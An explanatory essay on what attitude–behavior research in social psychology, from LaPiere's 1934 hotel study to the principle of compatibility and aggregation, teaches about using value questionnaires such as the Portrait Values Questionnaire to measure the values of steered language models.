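# What attitude–behavior research in social psychology teaches about measuring the values of steered language models

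## What does it mean to predict behavior from a questionnaire, for a person or a steered language model?

Attitude–behavior research in social psychology studies how well people's answers to questions about themselves predict what they do. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* traces the field's early doubts to Richard LaPiere's 1934 report on hotels and restaurants that served a Chinese couple, almost all of which later wrote that they would not serve Chinese guests. Researchers who work on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, now face a similar problem. They can change which values a model expresses, and they often check the change with a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people.

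Suppose a company wants an assistant that puts security above freedom. An engineer adds a short instruction ahead of every conversation. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) used one that begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values security" and goes on to name safety, stability and social order. The engineer then gives the model a value questionnaire with and without the instruction, which is an ordinary procedure. Say that, on a scale from 1 to 6, the instruction raises the average for security from 4 to 6 and lowers the average for independence from 5 to 3. Later, one user asks the model whether to leave a permanent job and start a business, and another asks it to clear out a folder that may hold the only copy of something. Someone has to decide how well the scores predict whether the model will lean toward the permanent job and whether it will check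 for a backup before it deletes anything.

The instruction mentions social order, and one questionnaire item describes a man who is concerned about social order. A model that only matched the words would get a higher security score, but so would a model whose behavior had changed broadly. We cannot tell the two apart from the scores alone.

The question is when a steered model's answers about its values predict how it will act, and which findings about people help to answer that. It matters more because questionnaires are so convenient. Yehudai and colleagues put more than five million questions to seven models, and no one could stage five million situations. The wording is fixed, so laboratories can compare results, and decades of human answers to the same items provide a baseline. To test behavior directly, a researcher has to build a situation, run the model in it, and decide what counts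 as the secure choice, then repeat this for each new situation.

### Attitudes, values, intentions and behavior

An *attitude* is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something, such as a park, an ethnic group, a policy or an act. Ajzen and colleagues stress that liking Yosemite National Park is a different attitude from liking the idea of visiting it. To measure an attitude toward an act, a sample item in Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* asks patients recovering from surgery to consider the next three months and rate "My exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times per week" on a seven-point scale from bad to good.

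An *intention* is a stated readiness to perform a particular act. A person can think very highly of exercise without intending to do any. On the matching item, the patients rate how likely it is that they intend to exercise that much over those three months.

*Behavior* is what the respondent then does. The University of Pennsylvania's *Health Behavior and Health Education* glossary defines it as an observable response in a given situation toward a given target. Here it would be the exercise sessions, which a researcher could count from a gym's entry log. Ajzen suggests the easier method of contacting the patients again after three months and asking whether they exercised. Their reply is a *self-report*, a respondent's answer to a question about its own values, attitudes, intentions or habits. Several of the human studies that report a link between attitude and "behavior" measured behavior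 this way, so they compare what people said at one time with what they said at another.

A *value* is broader than any of these. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that people rank by importance. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object or act. A sample item for the value of security describes a man with the sentence "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings," and respondents judge how much he resembles them.

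Most acts bear on several values at once. Going to church, in Schwartz's example, may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, excitement and independence. On this account, the tradeoff among competing values guides the act. A high score on one value therefore leaves much uncertain about how a person will act, even if they answer the questionnaire completely honestly.

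### Schwartz's ten values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's theory divides human values into ten types, and most of the language model experiments on values use his list. The table paraphrases the definitions in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), a guide to the questionnaires.

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating for oneself |
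| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | A safe and stable self, circle and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back acts that would upset others or break norms |
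| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The ten values form a circle. Neighboring values are easy to pursue together, and opposite ones conflict. Security sits opposite self-direction, the value closest to freedom, so the engineer's instruction pushes along an axis already in the theory. The circle can also be used to predict attitudes. Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that, among more than 35,000 Europeans, agreement that gay people should be free to live as they wish correlated positively with hedonism and universalism and negatively with conformity and tradition.

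The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Work on language models most often uses the 40-item version (PVQ-40), but there are also versions with 21 items and 57 items (PVQ-RR). Each item is a short portrait of a person's goals, followed by the question "How much like you is this person?" and six possible answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The respondent never has to name a value. Nine in ten people finish the 40 items within eight minutes, and Schwartz lists 36 language versions.

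The portraits deliberately leave out contexts such as work or family, because values are supposed to hold everywhere. This is sensible for measuring values, but it makes an act harder to predict, since an act always happens in a particular context. According to the principle of compatibility, an attitude predicts a behavior well when both are defined at the same level of generality.

A respondent's score for a value is the average over its items, but this raw average can mislead because some people say that nearly every portrait is like them. Suppose one respondent averages 5 on security and 5 on the whole questionnaire, while another averages 4 on security and 3 on the whole. The first has the higher raw score, but only the second ranks security above other things. Schwartz therefore recommends a correction, the simplest being to subtract the respondent's overall average. The first respondent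 then gets 0 for security and the second gets +1. An instruction that makes a model agree more with everything would raise its raw security score but not change its corrected score.

Schwartz warns that self-reports might largely be "lip-service to values", so it is critical to show that they relate to what people do. The evidence for this link covers choice of university major, voting, religious observance, consumer purchases and other behaviors. Not all of it is strong, as the figures on alcohol below show.

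Giving the PVQ to a language model takes some rewording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used several versions of the instructions, including two that human respondents don't get. In one, the model must answer as an individual reflecting on its "current internal state and preferences". In the other, it must consider the values typically associated with its responses and behavior, which is close to forecasting its own conduct.

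### Steering a model, and what counts as its behavior

*Steering* means changing which values a language model expresses. Researchers do it in four main ways:

- **Prompt.** The researcher writes the value into the text that the model reads before its task, as in the engineer's instruction. The wording matters: when Yehudai and colleagues gave only the name of a value, without the sentence describing it, the expected pattern of compatible and opposed values appeared only in part.
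- **Persona.** The researcher assigns the model a character, perhaps with an age, a job and a history, and the values come along with the character.
- **Further training.** The researcher adjusts the model's internal parameters on examples that express the value. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) did this with 594 short statements of the ten Schwartz values.
- **Intervention on activations.** The researcher finds a direction in the numbers that the model computes while it reads and writes, and pushes those numbers along it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) calls such directions "value vectors" and tested their effect on the PVQ in English and four other languages.

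*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* treats success on the questionnaire as only a first check. It tests the trained model on survey questions held back from training, and then separately on tasks meant to stand in for behavior.

What counts as behavior is less obvious for a model than for a person. It may be a choice in a task, such as a game that Yehudai and colleagues took from human research, in which the player either keeps 15 shekels or gives them up so that a partner and a charity each receive 15. It may be a tool call, which is a command the model issues to other software, for example to delete a file or send an email. Or it may be the text of an answer to a user. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) labels the advice a model gives for the Schwartz values it promotes, and counts self-direction only where the advice gives real weight to personal judgment, not wherever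 it mentions that the user has options. Such labels require a judge, and in that study the automated judge and the human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These three are not equally far from a questionnaire. A deleted file is gone, and advice can change what a user does. In the money game, a student who gives up 15 shekels is poorer afterwards, but a language model has no shekels to lose, so its "choice" looks a lot like a statement of intention. The word "behavior" in a paper's title can cover any of these, so it helps to check what the researchers counted.

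### How to read a correlation

Most results in this field come as a correlation, written *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two measures rise and fall together. To compute it, take each respondent's questionnaire score and express it as a distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation (the typical spread around that average). Call the result *x*. Do the same for the behavior and call it *y*. Then multiply each respondent's *x* by the same respondent's *y* and average the products:

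*r* = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ) / *n*

If people above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most products are positive and so is *r*. If the two measures have no linear relation, the positive and negative products roughly cancel and *r* is near zero.

The square of *r* is the share of variance explained. On this scale, the best straight-line guess at a person's behavior is *r* times that person's *x*. These guesses have a variance of *r*², out of a total of 1, and the remaining 1 - *r*² is variation in behavior that the questionnaire does not account for. A correlation of .30, for example, leaves 91 percent of the variance unexplained.

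Three values of the correlation *r* come up often, and Ajzen and colleagues report all of them. A 1995 meta-analysis by Kraus (a pooled analysis of earlier studies, here eight) found a correlation of .13 between general attitudes and single acts, and .54 between attitudes toward a specific act and the act itself. A 1969 review by Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and overt behavior rarely exceeded .30. The last column below assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. A questionnaire that didn't predict behavior at all would give 50 in that column.

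| *r* | Where it comes from | Variance explained | Of 100 people with above-average scores, how many are above average in the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| .13 | General attitude, single act | 1.7% | 54 |
| .30 | Wicker's rough ceiling | 9% | 60 |
| .54 | Attitude toward the act itself | 29% | 68 |

A correlation of .54 between attitude and behavior is good by the standards of the field, but predictions based on it are still wrong about individuals quite often. They are far more useful than predictions based on a correlation of .13, which are barely better than a coin flip.

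Even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Among 3,210 South Africans, Schwartz found that alcohol use correlated .12 with hedonism and -.18 with tradition. Both correlations were in the predicted direction and, because the sample was large, highly significant. But hedonism explains only about 1 percent of the variance in alcohol use, and tradition about 3 percent. Schwartz concludes that other factors are critical in how much people drink.

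For people, *r* is usually calculated across individuals. For language models, researchers have to decide what to treat as individuals, which could be different models, one model under different instructions, or repeated runs of the same prompt. Yehudai and colleagues built a simulated population from runs under ten value prompts and unprompted runs. They then correlated its table of value–behavior correlations with the human table. The best model averaged .68 over five measures, four of which were self-report questionnaires. This figure measures similarity of pattern, so it would be 1 if every correlation in the model were twice as strong as its human counterpart.

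The reason is that *r* ignores the average level and the scale of each measure. This is often useful. When Israeli students filled in the PVQ and an older Schwartz survey, the average importance of the ten values on one correlated .95 with the averages on the other, even though the two use different answer scales and their raw levels should not be compared. For steering, however, the correlation can be misleading. Imagine five versions of the engineer's assistant that score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on security and take the cautious option in 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 percent of trials. The correlation is exactly 1, but the version with the highest possible security score still takes the risk in 82 percent of trials. An instruction may also make every version much more cautious while the differences between their scores don't predict which is the most cautious. To know whether steering worked, an engineer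 needs both the correlation and the change in the rate of cautious choices with and without the instruction.

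## What did LaPiere and the early studies find?

In the early 1930s the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere spent two years traveling around the United States by car with a young Chinese couple. Many white Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people at the time, and federal law barred most Chinese immigrants. The three travelers stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away.

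About six months later, LaPiere mailed each establishment a questionnaire asking whether it would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Respondents could answer yes, no, or that it would depend on the circumstances. Of the 128 establishments that replied, 118 (92 percent) answered no and one answered yes.

Some later accounts wrongly say that LaPiere collected the refusals before the trip. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, get the order right but write that he "called" the proprietors, when he sent them a questionnaire. The order matters because LaPiere compared the answers with past behavior and did not use them to predict it, so the visits could have changed the answers, for instance by putting an owner off Chinese guests or by reassuring one. LaPiere waited six months to let the memory fade. For comparison, he also sent the question to hotels and restaurants the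 couple had never visited. Their answers were much the same, so the visits probably did not cause the refusals.

Nearly half of the establishments never replied, and we can't know what they would have answered. The replies that did arrive still show a gap between what businesses said and what they did. At most one of the 118 that said no had turned the couple away, so at least 117 wrote that they would not do something they had already done.

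We can't use the study to estimate a correlation between answers and behavior, though. All but one of the establishments served the couple, so there was almost no variation in behavior for the answers to predict. LaPiere found a gap between the average answer and the average behavior, but his figures don't show whether the owners with the most hostile views also treated the couple most coldly.

LaPiere concluded that a social attitude, as researchers usually measured it with questionnaires, was seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*). He argued that if attitudes were supposed to be habits that operate in particular circumstances, researchers had to learn about them mainly by watching people in those circumstances. He would have kept questionnaires for matters that stay symbolic, such as predicting votes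 from a survey of political attitudes. That exception has held up well. Marking a ballot is a lot like filling in a survey, and Jerolmack and Khan cite a correlation as high as .85 between attitudes and voting.

### Who answered the letter, and what were they answering?

The most damaging criticism, which Ronald Dillehay made in 1973, is that the person who served the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter. At a large hotel, a clerk might hand over the key and a manager might open the mail. Because LaPiere matched responses by establishment rather than by person, some of the inconsistencies he found may be ordinary disagreements between two employees.

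LaPiere's own presence is another problem, because a clerk who saw a white professor with the couple may have been more reluctant to refuse them. LaPiere knew this, so he let the couple ask for the room or enter the restaurant ahead of him whenever he could. He also concluded that a good reception depended on things that had little to do with race, such as neat clothes and a smile. The clerks were reacting to two particular people who made a good impression, but the letter mentioned only "members of the Chinese race", so an owner who read it could have pictured very different people.

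In a more recent study, described by Jerolmack and Khan, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) found that employers responded very differently to a described applicant and a real one. In a telephone survey, 61.7 percent said they would be willing to hire a hypothetical Black applicant with a criminal record. When young Black men presenting themselves as ex-offenders applied, 14.7 percent of employers called back. A callback commits an employer to much less than a job offer does, so the two figures, if anything, understate the gap. Pager and Quillian thought an employer could answer the survey sincerely and still act differently when an applicant appeared in person.

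LaPiere's businesses discriminated less in person than their survey answers suggested, while Pager and Quillian's employers discriminated more, so no fixed correction will predict behavior from survey answers. A researcher who expected the employers to follow LaPiere's pattern would have been badly wrong.

LaPiere also probably did not measure attitudes. He asked what the business would do, not whether the owner liked Chinese people. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued in 1975 that the answers are best seen as intentions. An owner with no personal dislike of Chinese guests might still have written "no" because of what other customers would think. The psychologist Donald Campbell offered another explanation in 1963, that refusing a couple to their faces is harder than refusing them by mail.

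Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that most readers have misunderstood what LaPiere was comparing. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so the hotels' actions showed their true attitudes, and the gap was between those attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. Sechrest goes further and calls it nonsense to worry that attitudes don't match behavior, because we infer attitudes only from behavior, and answering a question is also behavior.

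This reading is faithful to LaPiere, but both the visits and the letters are informative. If a Chinese traveler had written ahead for a room in 1932, the written refusal would have decided the matter. Jerolmack and Khan describe a similar case from a small town in Kansas, where the sociologist Charles Warriner found in the 1950s that residents condemned alcohol in public, drank moderately at home, and voted to keep the town officially dry. Their public statements predicted the vote well but were a poor guide to their drinking at home.

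Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, considers the study impossible to replicate today, but researchers have repeated parts of it. In 1952 Bernard Kutner, Carol Wilkins and Penny Yarrow reported that a Black woman and two white women had visited eleven restaurants, and all of them served the group. The researchers then wrote to the same restaurants requesting a reservation for a group that included Black guests, and none answered. Dillehay's objection applies here too, since the waiter and the person who handled reservations could easily have been different people.

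Adrienne Howerton, Andrea Meltzer and Michael Olson published a newer version of LaPiere's study in 2012, which Ajzen and colleagues summarize. They emailed bed and breakfasts to book a room for a honeymoon. Owners declined or ignored the request more often when the sender appeared to be a man with a male partner than when he appeared to be marrying a woman. The researchers found no such difference for women. They then telephoned a different sample of bed and breakfasts, and every one accepted the booking, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation.

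The pattern resembles LaPiere's, but Howerton and colleagues measured behavior in both conditions rather than comparing what owners said with what they did. An owner who declines a booking by email has turned away a customer, as has one who does so at the door. The conditions differed in how personal the contact was. Because each condition used a different group of establishments, the experiment can't show that any single owner was inconsistent.

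### Students who cheat, and Wicker's review

Stephen Corey, an educational psychologist, designed a study in 1937 that avoids most of these objections. He measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester and then let them score their own tests several times, so the same students who reported their attitudes had a real opportunity to cheat. Unlike LaPiere, Corey expected the attitudes to predict the behavior, but he found virtually no correlation between them.

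In a University of Maryland dissertation, *The Relationship between Overt Verbal Attitude Responses toward Cheating Behavior*, Alvernaz (1967) gave education students a 35-item questionnaire about cheating in college. Three weeks later, when their professor was absent by arrangement, Alvernaz played the class a taped statistics lecture, gave them a 30-question test, secretly recorded their answers and then had them correct their own papers. Any answer changed after Alvernaz recorded it was evidence of cheating. Alvernaz compared 33 students who had cheated with 33 who had not, matched by sex and class, and found no difference in their stated attitudes.

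With only 66 students, a correlation has to reach about .24 to be statistically significant, so Alvernaz could easily have missed a weak link, though a strong one is unlikely. The two groups did differ in how many errors they had made on the test, which makes sense because a student with nothing to correct has no reason to cheat, whatever their view of cheating. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found something similar in the late 1920s among schoolchildren in the fifth to eighth grades. When asked what was right and wrong, children who had cheated gave the same kinds of answers as those who had not, in about the same proportions.

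Ajzen and colleagues count at least 45 studies published by the late 1960s that compared people's stated attitudes with their observed behavior. Researchers had tried to predict absenteeism from job satisfaction, attendance at union meetings from attitudes toward unions, and conduct toward Black Americans from racial attitudes. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and found that few of the correlations exceeded .30 and many were near zero. He concluded that attitudes were considerably more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it.

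Wicker then questioned whether people have stable attitudes at all. If they did, those attitudes should shape both what they say and what they do, so the two should agree. He found "little evidence to support the postulated existence of stable, underlying attitudes". If such attitudes don't exist, even a better questionnaire would have nothing to measure.

Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, call the reaction among scholars "a real fracas". Critics could dismiss each earlier study for its own flaws, but this was harder once Wicker had put the results side by side. Only a year before, Gordon Allport, one of the founders of the field, had called attitude its most indispensable concept.

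As Herbert Kelman pointed out in 1974, however, Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where attitudes and behavior agreed much better. The review *Attitudes and behavior* reaches a more moderate conclusion from similar studies. Most of those it covers found a positive relation, large enough to suggest that something important was happening but too small for attitude questions to replace observations of behavior. This seems the fairer summary, because a correlation of .30, though weak, is hard to explain if people have no attitudes at all.

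After the Second World War, psychologists spent much of their effort on persuasion. They changed people's opinions, measured the change with a questionnaire, and assumed that behavior would follow. Five years before Wicker, Leon Festinger, best known for the theory of cognitive dissonance, observed in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* that only a few studies had checked whether it did. Anyone who steers language models should probably worry more about this gap. An engineer who adds an instruction about security and then looks only at the security score is also assuming that behavior will follow.

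### Literal and evaluative inconsistency

LaPiere's hotels and Corey's students were inconsistent in different ways, though they are usually cited together as examples of people saying one thing and doing another. Ajzen and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 1976 paper by Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson, call LaPiere's case *literal inconsistency*: someone says they will do a particular thing and does not do it, or the reverse. The question and the act are about the same thing, as when LaPiere asked businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, which they had already done.

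In *evaluative inconsistency*, a general attitude fails to predict a particular act. Corey asked students what they thought of cheating, not whether they would change their answers on a particular test. A student can disapprove of cheating in general and still change two answers to avoid failing a course. Such a student may be weak or self-serving, but their questionnaire answer was not false.

Two studies from the 1950s and 1960s make the contrast clearer because both involve the same act, posing for a photograph with a Black person of the opposite sex. Melvin DeFleur and Frank Westie measured white participants' general attitudes toward Black Americans and then asked them to pose. The attitudes did not predict who would agree, which is evaluative inconsistency. Lawrence Linn found literal inconsistency when he asked white women whether they would be willing to pose and later asked them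 to consent to a photograph. Fifty-nine percent of the women showed a discrepancy between what they had said and what they did, and it was largest among those who had expressed the more favorable attitudes.

A steered model can be inconsistent in both ways. Suppose the engineer's assistant scores 6 out of 6 on security and then deletes the folder without looking for a backup. This is evaluative inconsistency, and it may have an innocent explanation, such as the model giving more weight to doing what the user asked. Now suppose the engineer had asked, "If a user tells you to delete a folder that may hold the only copy of something, will you check for a backup first?", and the model had answered yes. If it then deletes the folder without checking, the inconsistency is literal and much harder to excuse.

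Most of the cases in Wicker's review were evaluative. Ajzen and colleagues attribute this to how researchers designed their studies at the time. The researchers were interested in broad subjects such as prejudice, religiosity or labor relations, so they chose or built a questionnaire about the whole subject. Then, for practical reasons, they picked one easily observed act and hoped it would represent the rest.

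In some studies, the behavior measured had very little to do with the attitude questionnaire. In a 1963 experiment by Philip Himelstein and James Moore, white students watched a Black or a white person, secretly working with the researchers, sign or refuse to sign a petition for longer library hours. The researchers then recorded whether each student followed that example. A student's racial attitudes might have had a small effect on this decision, but how often the student used the library would also have affected it. The attitude scores failed to predict who signed, but this showed little about whether racial attitudes affect behavior in general.

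Even early evidence suggested that the choice of question mattered. Silverman (1969), in *The Importance of the Social Context on Verbal Expressions of Racial Discrimination*, asked white homeowners in Lansing, Michigan, to sign a petition for open housing, the principle that owners should sell or rent regardless of race. Saying on a questionnaire that they would sign such a petition was a significantly better predictor of signing than saying that they would sell their own home to any qualified buyer. This fits the principle of compatibility, since both questions were about housing and race but only the first was about signing a petition.

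### Attempts to repair the questionnaires

Many psychologists first suspected that the respondents were lying. People want to look good, so they might hide prejudice or overstate their honesty on a questionnaire and then act on their real attitudes. If so, researchers needed a measure that respondents couldn't fake.

Psychologists had already invented several indirect measures of attitudes. In Kenneth Hammond's error-choice technique, from 1948, respondents take what looks like a test of factual knowledge. Both answers offered to a question are wrong, in opposite directions, and the one a respondent picks is supposed to reveal their attitude. In a plausibility test, which Patricia Waly and Stuart Cook published in 1965, respondents judge how convincing various arguments are, on the theory that people find arguments for their own side more convincing. Other researchers recorded sweating, heart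 rate or pupil size, which people can't easily control.

These measures did not solve the problem. Few researchers tested whether the measures predicted behavior, probably because doing so was expensive and required special skills. Some of the disguised tests, such as asking people to interpret inkblots, were too unreliable to use. Many of the bodily measures seemed to detect how aroused people were rather than whether they were for or against something, and a racing heart can accompany either. Louise Kidder and Donald Campbell reviewed the evidence in 1970 and found that plain questionnaires predicted behavior better than disguised tests in the few studies that had compared them.

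Some respondents may have been dishonest, but nobody could show that dishonesty was the main reason for the weak correlations. Evaluative inconsistency would remain even if every respondent were honest. For example, if Corey had known for certain that his students sincerely disapproved of cheating, he would still not have known which of them would change their answers.

The second repair started from a theory, held by many psychologists, that an attitude has three parts: what someone believes about a thing, how they feel about it, and how they are inclined to act toward it. Most questionnaires produced a single score for how favorable a person was, which seemed to capture only the feelings. Perhaps researchers had measured the wrong part and should have asked about inclinations to act.

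Thomas Ostrom tested this in 1969 with attitudes toward the church. He wrote separate scales for beliefs, feelings and inclinations to predict behavior such as attending services, giving money and meditating. The scales for the three parts correlated so strongly with each other that a later reanalysis found virtually no evidence that they measured different things. None of them predicted behavior well. The median correlation with behavior was .19, which leaves more than 96 percent of the variance unexplained, and the scale for inclinations did no better than the others.

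Two years later Kothandapani did much the same for birth control, measuring feelings with items such as "The very thought of birth control disgusts me" and inclinations with items such as an offer to speak publicly about its merits. The scales predicted whether people used contraception, with a median correlation of .68. The inclination scale did slightly better, but the belief and feeling scales also did well, so the division into three parts can't explain why Kothandapani succeeded where Ostrom had not. Ajzen and colleagues point instead to what the scales asked about. Kothandapani asked about using birth control and then predicted its use, whereas Ostrom asked about the church as a whole and then predicted particular acts such as giving money.

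### LaPiere's problems in a test of a language model

LaPiere's mistakes would be easy to repeat with a language model, beginning with the one Dillehay pointed out. A company usually gives its assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Suppose the engineer gives the value questionnaire under a system prompt that contains only the sentence about security. The finished product runs under a longer prompt, with added instructions to work quickly, avoid unnecessary questions and use certain tools.

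The engineer did not give the model the questionnaire under the longer prompt, so if the product then deletes a folder without checking for a backup, we can't conclude that the model's behavior contradicts its answers. The same network produced the answers and the deletion, just as the same hotel wrote the letter and rented the room, but in both cases something that affects the outcome changed in between. The engineer should therefore put the whole product prompt, including the tool descriptions, before both the questionnaire and the task. If the scores and the behavior still disagree, a difference in prompts can't be the reason.

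Anything in the task that pushes every version of the model toward the same choice has the same effect as LaPiere standing beside the couple. For example, the deletion tool might warn that no backup exists and require a confirmation. Nearly every version of the assistant would then stop, with or without the instruction about security, and the engineer would learn about as little from the correlation as LaPiere could have learned from 250 acceptances and one refusal. It is worth running the unsteered model first to check that it is sometimes careful and sometimes not.

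The questionnaire also describes a value in general terms, while a task presents a particular case. In the questionnaire, the model reads about a man who wants to live in secure surroundings. In the task, it might see a folder called "old drafts" and a user who is in a hurry. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model will recognize that security is at stake. Behavior departed from answers in opposite directions in LaPiere's study of hotels and Pager and Quillian's study of employers, so we should not assume we know which way a model's behavior will depart from its answers.

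Missing answers could also mislead an engineer. If a model declines to answer some items on the grounds that it has no personal values, and the engineer drops those runs, the average covers only the remaining runs, much as LaPiere's 92 percent covers only the 128 of 251 establishments that replied.

LaPiere waited half a year before sending his questionnaire, hoping that the owners would have forgotten his friends by then. A model raises a similar problem if it gets the questionnaire after the task in the same conversation, because its earlier actions are still in the context and can affect its answers. The engineer can avoid this much more easily than LaPiere could by opening a new conversation, provided that the product does not carry memories over from the old one.

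## When do attitudes predict behavior well?

Corey measured students' attitudes toward cheating with an established and reliable scale, but Armitage and Christian report that these attitudes correlated only .02 with what the students did. A more precise scale would hardly have improved the correlation. In the mid-1970s, Fishbein and Ajzen argued that researchers kept pairing broad questions such as Corey's with narrow acts, and that attitudes would predict behavior well once the questions and acts matched in breadth.

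### Target, action, context and time

Ajzen and colleagues describe a single behavior as an action directed at a target, in some context and at some time. Their example is enrolling in a continuing education course at a local community college the next time the college offers it. A researcher might care about exactly that behavior, or only about whether the person enrolls in such a course anywhere within a year.

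| Element | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Enrolling | Enrolling |
| Target | A continuing education course | A continuing education course |
| Context | A local community college | Left open |
| Time | The next time the college offers it | Any time in the next 12 months |

The principle of compatibility requires the attitude question to have the same four elements as the behavior. For the narrow version, the researcher asks people how good or bad it would be to enroll in the course at the community college the next time it runs. For the broad version, the researcher leaves out the college and asks about enrolling within the next 12 months. Either version works if the researcher then measures the behavior the question described. For example, someone who dislikes the community college but signs up for a class across town has enrolled under the broad definition but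 not the narrow one.

A very general question can be compatible with a behavior if the behavior is equally general. An attitude toward religion, with no action, context or time specified, is compatible with everything a person does about religion over a long period, but it is a poor match for whether that person goes to church next Sunday.

The coding takes some judgment. Armitage and Christian illustrate the four elements with a person who exercises, giving a gym as the context, the coming week as the time, and getting fit as the target. But getting fit is arguably a reason for exercising, and another researcher might say that exercise has no target. This hardly matters within one study, provided that the question and the behavior use the same words. It matters more when someone rates old studies for how well their questions and behaviors matched.

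### Evidence that matching helps

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, rated earlier studies by how closely the attitude measured matched the behavior. They found strong relations only where the two matched in at least target and action. Ajzen and colleagues add that the degree of compatibility correlated .83 with the size of the attitude–behavior relation. This correlation treats each study as one data point, so differences in matching account for about 69 percent of the variance in the studies' results. It does not mean that a well-matched attitude correlates .83 with behavior, which would be extraordinarily high.

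The .83 is impressive, but Ajzen and Fishbein judged the match in studies whose results were already published, and those studies differed in many ways besides how well their measures matched. For example, the studies of birth control and of the church had different respondents and looked at different kinds of acts. A fairer test keeps the people and the act the same and changes only the question.

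In *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) surveyed women over time and recorded whether they used the contraceptive pill. According to a textbook figure in Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, use of the pill was unrelated to women's general attitudes toward birth control but correlated with their attitudes toward the pill and toward taking it. Armitage and Christian give correlations of .08 for the most general attitude and .57 for the most specific, an increase from less than 1 percent of variance explained to 32 percent.

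The general question about birth control failed to predict Pill use because a woman can wholeheartedly favor birth control without taking the Pill. She might use a diaphragm or be trying for a baby that year. Her answer to the general question would be sincere, but it wouldn't reflect either fact. When the question is about taking the Pill, she can take both into account.

*Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies, provides the best evidence because it isolates eight studies that varied compatibility while holding everything else constant. Those eight produced the two correlations in the earlier table, .54 for the attitude toward the act and .13 for the general attitude. Across all 88 studies, attitudes were also more strongly related to behavior when people were certain of them, held them steadily or had direct experience of the subject. The relation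 tended to be weaker in studies of students than in studies of other people, which matters when interpreting Corey and Alvernaz.

Individual studies with matched questions mostly land in the same region. Ajzen and colleagues describe several:

- Antony Manstead and two coauthors asked women late in pregnancy about breastfeeding as opposed to bottle feeding. Six weeks after the birth, the women reported how they had fed their babies. The correlation was .67.
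- Deborah Terry and Joanne O'Leary asked about exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next fortnight. Two weeks later they asked whether people had done exactly that, and found a correlation of .53.
- Brian McMillan and Mark Conner asked about using LSD, amphetamines, cannabis and ecstasy over the next six months. Correlations with reported use ranged from .35 to .58, depending on the drug.

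Schulze and Wittmann (2003), however, reanalyzed 27 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* and concluded that compatibility made a consistent but rather small difference. Those studies all tested theories that Fishbein and Ajzen had built around matched measures, so most of them probably matched their questions fairly well already, and comparing good matches with slightly better ones would not reveal much. Schulze and Wittmann also list the average attitude–behavior correlations from five earlier meta-analyses, which range from .21 in a set of 19 studies to .47 in a set of 138. The other three, including Kraus's full set, are .38 or .39. Wicker's rough ceiling of .30 looks too low for the literature as a whole, though most of these averages are still well below .54.

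Later researchers have looked for other ways a question and an act can match. Attitudes based mostly on feelings predict people's choice of dessert better than their choice of computer. Attitudes based on weighing up a computer's usefulness are better predictors of the computer choice. In another study, when people reported their attitudes with passive behaviors in mind, their answers predicted passive behavior better than active behavior. Ajzen and colleagues reserve judgment on how useful these distinctions will be.

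### General attitudes and broad patterns of behavior

Matching also works in the other direction. A researcher who has measured only a general attitude can measure behavior just as generally by recording many different acts and adding them up. This is usually called aggregation.

Louis Thurstone, who developed one of the first methods for measuring attitudes, wrote in 1931 that two people may be equally favorable toward something and yet act in quite different ways that have only their favorableness in common. This is why an attitude may predict a single behavior poorly. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of a church, where one supporter gives money, another gives time, and a third organizes the picnic. To a researcher who records only donations, the second and third supporters will seem not to act on their attitudes.

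In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes toward religion with several questionnaires and asked which of 100 religious behaviors each person performed. The attitudes typically predicted any single behavior poorly, but they correlated between .61 and .71 with the total across all 100. The questionnaires were the same in both comparisons, so bad attitude scales could not explain the failure to predict single behaviors.

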